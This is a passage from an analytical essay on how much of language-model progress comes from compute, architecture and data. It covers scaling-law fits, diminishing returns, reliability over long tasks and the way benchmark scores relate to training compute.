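The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress in methods. If better methods lead laboratories to train on less text, the fit overestimates that progress.

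There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β, the return to more text, at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. With so small a return to text, the fit attributes the rest of the improvement to the passage of time. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the rate of progress may be overstated ninefold, which would reduce it from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1. But the two values could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues put the difference down to the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill says the direction of the bias is hard to know. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the bias was downward and 93% when it was upward.

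### Rebuilding the old models

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the compute and the method separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to account for the factor of 22,000 this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They published the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it. The figures below are from the revision unless marked otherwise.

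They began with ablations, putting old components back into a modern model and measuring how much worse it performed. They replaced rotary position encoding with sine-wave encoding, RMSNorm with LayerNorm, and gated feed-forward layers with plain ones, and returned to an older schedule for the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

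They took three more factors from other papers: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the earlier factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They therefore tested whether the gains grow with scale by training transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTM's disadvantage grew from 7.9 times at a higher loss to 29 times at a lower one.

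To extrapolate, they fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one built from older parts and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the older transformer trains with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match it. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.33, which means it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

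On these curves, the gap is a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the budget for 2023, from a trend line for notable models. At that budget, about seven orders of magnitude higher, the gap is a factor of about 1,300. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with the 2023 budget, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

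They split the 1,300 in two. Until 2022 most laboratories followed advice from OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan, who recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper then showed that they should have used much more text. The correction was worth 3.7 times at the 2023 budget, which leaves 352 for the move from the LSTM to a transformer trained on Kaplan's advice. Everything else they treated as constant across scales, with a combined factor of 2.6:

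352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and everything else for 12%. These shares are calculated from the natural logarithms of the three factors, which are 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96 and sum to 8.13. The unrounded total gain is 3,360, compared with 6,930 in the first version.

The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but that figure covers nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues count eleven, from 2012. Over eleven years, a halving every 8.4 months gives about 54,000, which is 16 times the revised total. Ho and colleagues' interval is so wide that it would have contained almost any answer, so agreement with it adds little support. The growing gap between the two designs is better evidence, because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly, though over a limited range.

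### How the order of events divides the credit

There is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and architecture when a gain grows with scale. For example, a well-balanced transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses 13 million times as much compute as an LSTM trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP. The total improvement is about 17 billion times, because an LSTM would need that much more compute to match the transformer.

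If the company scales up first and changes its method afterwards, the change is worth a factor of about 1,300 and gets 30% of the credit, leaving 70% for compute. If it changes its method first, the change is worth a factor of about 6 and gets 8%, leaving 92% for compute. Averaging the two orders gives compute 81%, which is within Ho and colleagues' range of 60% to 95%, although they were dividing a fall in prediction error.

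The claim that gains came mainly from compute therefore holds up for text prediction until 2023, whichever order one counts the factors in. But much of the gain from compute depended on the transformer, because the same chips would have improved an LSTM far less.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which compares efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute, using projections from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. In those projections, methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it actually did. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with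 fixed compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an even more extreme model, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so if T stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising once it reached T². The paper describes this as an extreme case. It also says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that a constant multiplier is the wrong model, which is too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation.

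Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that measured progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline, which they call reference dependence. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer with a mixture of experts each year and changes nothing else. Measured against an LSTM, its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The C^0.33 rule gives nearly the same figure. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the gap grows by a factor of 4.5^0.33, or 1.64. Measured against a dense transformer, which has no mixture of experts, the advantage stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly progress is zero.

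Forecasts of how much next year's model will gain from better methods should use this year's model as the baseline. Part of the threefold yearly progress reported in older papers is the transformer's growing lead over a design that frontier companies no longer use. Multiplying that rate by the growth in compute counts some of the effect of compute twice.

However, zero is probably too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts also grows with compute. The estimated gains are 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies differ on how fast the gain grows, but both estimates are well above the constant factor of 2.

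None of this shows that the returns to scaling are falling. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM means that the LSTM's returns fall faster, which could happen whether the transformer's own returns were healthy or poor.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and V4-Pro uses about 1,700 times as many for each token. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the losses the curve predicts within the range they measured. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the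 total.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. They used a single-layer LSTM and scaled it only by making it wider, because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. But the Google translation system that the first transformer beat used eight LSTM layers, so depth must help at some scale. The short training passages, only 128 tokens long, also limited the transformer by giving attention little chance to use distant text.

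They also used a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The xLSTM, its modern relative, outperformed a transformer throughout the range that Beck and colleagues tested. So the gap in exponents measures the gain from replacing the old LSTM, and attention may not have been the only way to achieve it.

Some people doubt that the transformer deserves so much credit, because progress in text prediction seems to have continued smoothly through 2017. Ho and colleagues tested for a break by letting the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year. They found clearly faster progress after the start of 2017, but only a slight difference when they chose any other year from 2016 to 2020. Overall, they saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration. They had little data from before 2017, so the test is weak evidence either way.

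The smooth trend is still hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. According to Forethought, an earlier version of their paper put the transformer's gain at 91-fold for 2017 compute budgets. At threefold progress a year, that is about four years of improvement at once, which should be visible in the trend. Vaswani and colleagues' own comparison showed a smaller gain, with a better translation score for a seventh of the compute. The extrapolation may be too steep, or researchers may have needed several years to learn to use the new design well. I find both plausible, and the data aren't enough to distinguish them.

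### What better data contributed

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and how well a model predicts a fixed text is a poor measure of gains from better data. A model trained on carefully chosen textbooks may answer exam questions much better and still be no better at predicting ordinary web pages. Ho and colleagues couldn't isolate these gains either. Their formula doesn't show whether models needed less text because the text was better or because the models learned more from it.

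Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, whose architecture and training setup he calls practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He attributes Qwen3's much higher benchmark scores to its training text, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He adds that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test.

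He admits he offers little detailed evidence. To settle the matter, he proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

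At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The product of those two factors is 44, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The gains therefore overlap a great deal when measured in compute, which is what a forecaster multiplies. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but that finding is about test scores, where adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation.

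Patel and Han's result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because each study leaves out the other's largest items. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and chose the best balance of model size and training text for every combination, so their figures could not include the move from the LSTM or the Chinchilla correction. Both teams find that the many smaller changes to the model together produced a gain of only a few times.

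Patel and Han themselves say that data may matter less at the frontier. A small model has limited capacity and gains from careful selection, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

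The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES favours training on ordinary English prose. A coding test might have reversed the order. A compute multiplier also doesn't capture everything that recipes contribute. Patel and Han think model research helped mainly by keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP can't show.

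Other measurements of datasets show smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison that claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets in it are within a factor of three of one another.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar division by a rougher route. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method have been worth less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check he uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

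6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (code tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He picked factors to fit the total, so the match shows only that his account is possible. He also says he is no expert and has never trained a language model. Still, his 5 for methods and 8 for data are not far from Patel and Han's 3.7 and 12.0, which came from experiments he hadn't seen.

### Why yearly estimates run from 1.3 to 60

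Estimates of yearly progress in methods differ by more than a factor of 40, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | Measured on | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Judgement from published results | Core learning methods since 2018, without the Chinchilla correction | About 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy tests | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57 |
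| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, against an LSTM | Mostly the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | All pretraining methods and data | About 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | The most capable models | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Scher, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | Models catching up with a level already reached | 16 to 60 |

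The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. Their formula is

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that share a recipe and differ in compute. Capability that rises faster than k × log(compute) then counts as an improvement in b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

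They had enough data for only three model families, all Meta's, with four models each. The estimates are 5 times a year for the first Llama family, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. When k is low, compute appears to contribute little, so the formula attributes more of the rise to methods. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. They also assumed that k never changes, which rules out gains that grow with scale.

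The highest figures, from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls once some model has reached it. Companies that are catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the earlier Google model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Such gains rapidly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, but they do less for a company trying to build the best model in the world, because it has no better model to learn from.

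Anson Ho, who led both studies that bear his name, wrote that newsletter in 2026 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The estimates he collected have error bars running from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and it includes gains from reasoning training, which most of the other figures omit. He accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating for his 2024 estimate. He also calls Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation heroic, and notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that, but better data might.

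The high estimates are the ones to use when forecasting how soon cheap models will match today's best. Patel and Han's 1.57 is the nearest evidence for how much the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, but it comes from small models and leaves out reasoning training and privately made data. It is probably too low for a frontier company, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Fewer parameters, but not as much less compute

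One of the small models that Hooker cites in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* is Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, which outperforms Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Llama has 22 times fewer parameters. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, and the institute trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule:

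Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 × 10⁹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about 5 times less training compute, because its training used more text. On a logarithmic scale, the extra text offset nearly half of the difference in size, and adding text is also a form of scaling.

A gain of at least 5 in seven months is still large, but a pair chosen because it is striking can't give an average rate of progress. Size still helped within the Llama 3 family. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter version on about the same amount of text, so it used nearly nine times the compute. By Meta's figures, the larger model scored 82.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the smaller one scored 68.4.

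## Work out what a scaling law predicts about returns

Anyone who says the returns to scaling are falling needs to say what returns they expected. Scaling laws provide that expectation. Researchers fit them to results from many small and medium-sized models, then use them to predict the loss of a larger one.

### How researchers arrived at the law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against model size, data or compute on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line, which indicates a power law. When compute C was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%. Their formula lets loss fall all the way towards zero, although they wrote that performance must flatten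 out before then.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a limit into the formula. This is the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla. The team trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on finite text. Together the penalties make up the reducible loss. A and B set how large they are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

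The team also estimated the best model size without this formula, by training several sizes on each of nine compute budgets and seeing which did best. Both methods suggested that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. One reason for the difference was that Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

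The formula has held up better than the first numbers in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the original values fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding made the mismatch worse. The original values also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit, which agrees with 20, is

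L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. That is a perplexity of about 7.2, compared with 6.2 for a perfect model. The last two terms, which are the reducible part, make up 8% of the loss.

### From size and data to compute

A forecaster usually knows more about compute than about N and D, so it helps to have the law in terms of compute alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the steps. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a given C a larger model means less text, and D = C/(6N). If the model is too small, the first penalty dominates, and if it is too large, the second does. At the best size a small change in N makes no difference to the loss, which gives the condition

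α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio at every budget. For that to hold while ND grows in proportion to C, N has to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either into its penalty gives the same power of C:

L = E + K × C^(−g), where g = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant. The exponent g is smaller than both α and β because each increase in compute is used for both a larger model and more text. If α and β are equal, g is half of either.

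Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give g = 0.154, and the corrected exponents give 0.178. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a separate fit to 54 training runs on a public web collection, with α and β both set to 0.353, which gives 0.176. Gundlach and colleagues measured the lowest value, 0.093, for their modern transformer.

| Source of the exponent | g | Reducible loss that 10 times the compute removes | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Reducible loss removed each year if compute grows fivefold |
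|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | About 1,700 times | 14% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | About 90 times | 22% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.176 | 33% | About 51 times | 25% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | About 49 times | 25% |

Reducible loss scales as compute to the power −g. With g = 0.154, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss to 10^(−0.154) = 0.70 of its previous value, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes a little under three years, or more than four and a half if g = 0.093.

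Small differences in g matter this much because the halving factor grows exponentially with 1/g. The estimate of g also depends on E, the loss floor, which nobody can observe directly. If researchers assume a higher floor, less of the measured loss counts as reducible, and the reducible part appears to fall faster. Gundlach and colleagues' models were very small, so the other three values are probably a better guide for large models. But those values also come from models far smaller than today's, trained on text that laboratories have since improved on.

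Better methods can change the scaling law in two ways. A method that lowers A and B by the same fraction has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale. If a method raises g, that factor grows with compute, as it did when the transformer replaced the LSTM. The evidence on how often methods raise g is mixed. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical preprint, cites experiments on artificial languages with a nested structure in which convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did. It also cites work in which the exponent for data stayed stable under several changes. If methods only multiply compute, and do so by a further factor of three each year while compute itself grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. With g = 0.154, reducible loss then falls by 34% a year, compared with 22% from compute alone.

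### What "returns are now diminishing" can mean

The scaling law has always predicted diminishing returns per unit of compute. Suppose the reducible loss is 100 units and g is 0.154. Successive tenfold increases in compute leave 70, 49, 34 and 24 units, so they remove 30, 21, 15 and 10. After a tenfold increase, one more operation reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as it did before. Returns diminish this way even when every model lands exactly on the curve. Altman's remark that intelligence grows as the log of resources also fits the law, if one measures intelligence by the negative log of the reducible loss.

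The claim that returns are now diminishing therefore adds something to the scaling law only if it means that loss is above the fitted curve, that each reduction in loss improves capability less than before, or that each reduction costs more than it is worth.

To show that loss lies above the curve, a laboratory has to record a prediction before a large run, based on smaller runs with the same data and method, and then compare it with the result. A gap that widened from one model to the next would be strong evidence, much stronger than a single miss. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss closely from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies seldom publish losses, and it was missing from the argument over GPT-4.5, covered in the next section.

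Even with the losses in hand, a forecaster can see a failure where there is none. The compute form assumes the best balance of size and text, and companies often depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget only, and that companies train small models on far more text to make them cheap to run. Llama 3 8B had almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected fit its reducible loss would be 0.205, while a well-balanced model with the same compute would reach 0.151. Llama would appear 36% above the curve although it was exactly where the full formula puts a model of its size and data. (This stretches the fit to 30 times more text than any run behind it, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

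The curve itself can also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula poorly predicted larger runs across a fifty-fold gap in compute, and the errors grew with the gap. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes less than two and a half years to grow fifty-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that the line relating compute to the best loss was slightly curved, so fits to small and large models gave different projections. They left the matter for later work.

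A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, and its loss on ordinary web pages was only 3.5% lower, but it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. To show that the same drop in loss now brings a smaller gain in capability than before, researchers would need to measure both in a series of models that differ only in scale, using a test on which none of them scores close to the maximum.

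The third meaning depends on prices and customers, which don't appear in the law, so judging returns in this sense requires data on costs and revenues. If the last training run cost 1 billion dollars and the next one costs 10 billion, the next run is worth doing when the better model brings in at least 9 billion more over its life than the last one did. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even shrinking improvements may justify rising costs, since a small gain can make a system usable for something valuable.

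### The argument from small exponents

In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), the physicists Sauro Succi, Peter Coveney and Alex Hansen argue that the exponents alone are enough to show that the returns to scaling are poor. They put typical values at 0.05 to 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. In numerical physics, a method that needs four times the resources to halve its error already counts as poor. They accept that more resources still lower the loss, and that scaling has not hit a wall in that sense, but they call the regime unsustainable and the pursuit of size "a sure recipe for energy burnout".

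One objection is that the small exponents describe total loss, including the floor that no model can remove. With the floor subtracted, the exponent for model size or data is about a third. Succi and colleagues reply that the floor is what matters in practice. They calculate a running exponent, the local slope of total loss on a logarithmic plot. If the floor is 10% of the starting loss, it exceeds the remaining reducible loss once the scale passes 729 in their units, which is far smaller than any modern dataset. Beyond that scale, total loss falls slowly even if the underlying exponent is large.

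Their arithmetic is right. The running exponent for compute is g times the reducible share of the loss. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the corrected fit gives a reducible share of 28%. Since g is 0.178, the running exponent is 0.178 × 0.28 = 0.050, the same as Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. For Chinchilla it is only 0.014.

But this undermines their conclusion. The running exponent falls towards zero as a model approaches perfect prediction, so by this measure the best possible model would have the worst returns. Halving Chinchilla's total loss is also impossible, however much compute is used, because it would mean reaching 0.99, far below the floor of 1.82. The 1,024-fold figure therefore applies to an impossible goal, which no company needs to reach anyway. The floor also invalidates the comparison with numerical physics, where a good simulation can bring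 its error as close to zero as the physicist likes.

Succi and colleagues also argue from theory that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the data. They take d to be around 100 for language, which gives an exponent of 0.04. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent for model size that is more than eight times as large. Succi and colleagues also introduce the relation as a lower bound, which can't show that an exponent must stay small.

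Each halving of even the reducible part still takes somewhere between 49 and 1,700 times the compute. Whether that is unsustainable depends on the energy each operation takes and the value of the result, which the exponent does not measure.

### How small gains in reliability compound

The main reply to the sceptics is that a small improvement in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. The length H at which it has an even chance is therefore

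H = ln 0.5 / ln p

The task length H is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would show up as a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but H grows about tenfold. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H.

LeCun used the same assumptions in 2023 to argue against language models, because p^t shrinks towards zero as a text gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used them to argue that exponential growth in the length of task can look like a slowdown on a short test. If H doubles at regular intervals, the accuracy per step goes from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each gain is smaller than the last.

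The formula doesn't give the compute needed for each halving of the error rate. If error rates fell in proportion to reducible loss, which nobody has established, H would grow as C^g. With g = 0.154, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by 43%, and doubling their length would take 90 times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, H would rise by 28% a year. By 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, which means it more than tripled each year. Compounding can't account for that rise if errors fall only as fast as pretraining loss, so the rest must come from better methods, reasoning training or a faster fall in errors.

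The reliability needed per step also depends on how often the whole task must succeed. A model with 99% reliability per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, but a customer who needs that task to succeed 99 times in 100 needs a model with 99.985% reliability per step.

### Whether the steps are independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly matter. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The instructions contained everything it needed, so a failure late in the task had to be one of execution.

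They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and allowing no written working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink, though there were at most four sizes per family. Even so, Qwen3 32B's chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Accuracy was falling as the task went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant p was wrong.

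To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns at chosen rates. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed almost perfect for 100 turns with a correct record but got worse with a faulty one. Scaling up reduced the trouble with long texts but not this effect, which they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

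Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same regardless of the errors in the record. This may be because of their training, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record. Deleting past turns also helped models without reasoning.

Another experiment measured how many words a model could add up in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, the results for GPT-5 and Claude would imply 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. A test of single steps would hardly detect that difference. But a model can add numbers in parallel, and real work offers many possible actions and several good plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that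 success on their task is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient.

Dependence can also lengthen the horizon. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy for it, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 98%. The average error rate is 1.05%, for which the formula gives 66 steps. But half of all tasks still succeed at 111 steps, because most of the easy ones succeed at lengths where most of the hard ones fail. Self-correction also lengthens the horizon, since a programmer's error does little harm if a test catches it. Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar result in theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He finds that errors build up only to a limit when each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, which he takes to be true of code, and that occasional checks by a reliable verifier reduce the build-up further.

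A forecaster can therefore use the compounding formula to explain why progress may continue even when benchmark scores are flat, but shouldn't use it to convert a benchmark score into a task length. Researchers have to measure performance on long tasks directly to find that length.

### Benchmark scores follow compute less closely than loss does

Most evidence about returns in public debate consists of benchmark scores, which must flatten as they approach 100%, whether or not the models' progress has slowed. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro scores and interprets its flattening as a wall in scaling, but the flattening comes from his choice of curve. He also uses 0.34, the exponent for model size, as the exponent for compute. This is more than twice the correct value and makes the loss fall too fast. By his own figures, going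 from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute, a fairly small increase for halving the errors.

Older estimates from CSET show the same effect. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of computer-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion to 90%. The gains in percentage points shrink quickly, but the failure rate falls by 29% with the first tenfold increase in budget and by about 20% with each later one, roughly following a power law. CSET added that the best actual results already exceeded these estimates because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

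Scores on some tests may level off below 100% for another reason. Majumdar argues that when a question doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, no model, however large, can be fully reliable. He finds that top scores on writing benchmarks cluster well below the maximum, while those on mathematics benchmarks cluster only near it. This fits his theory, though disagreement among the people or programs that mark the writing could produce the same pattern.

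*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of scores and compute. It combines about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models with new evaluations of more than 2,000 further models on the same six benchmarks. Among base models, which have had only pretraining, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. In a controlled series of runs, loss doesn't rise with compute in this way. Scores are also affected by chance and by differences in training text and answer format.

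The pattern was steadier for the best results after further training. For each level of pretraining compute, the team used an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that only 2% of such models exceed. They then tested the curves from one period on models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute improved the predictions moderately.

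The clearest exception was difficult mathematics, where the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising. The improvement may have come from training and computation outside pretraining, but on a chart of scores against pretraining compute alone, it looks like a better return on pretraining.

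## Tell a failing scaling trend from a change in where compute is spent

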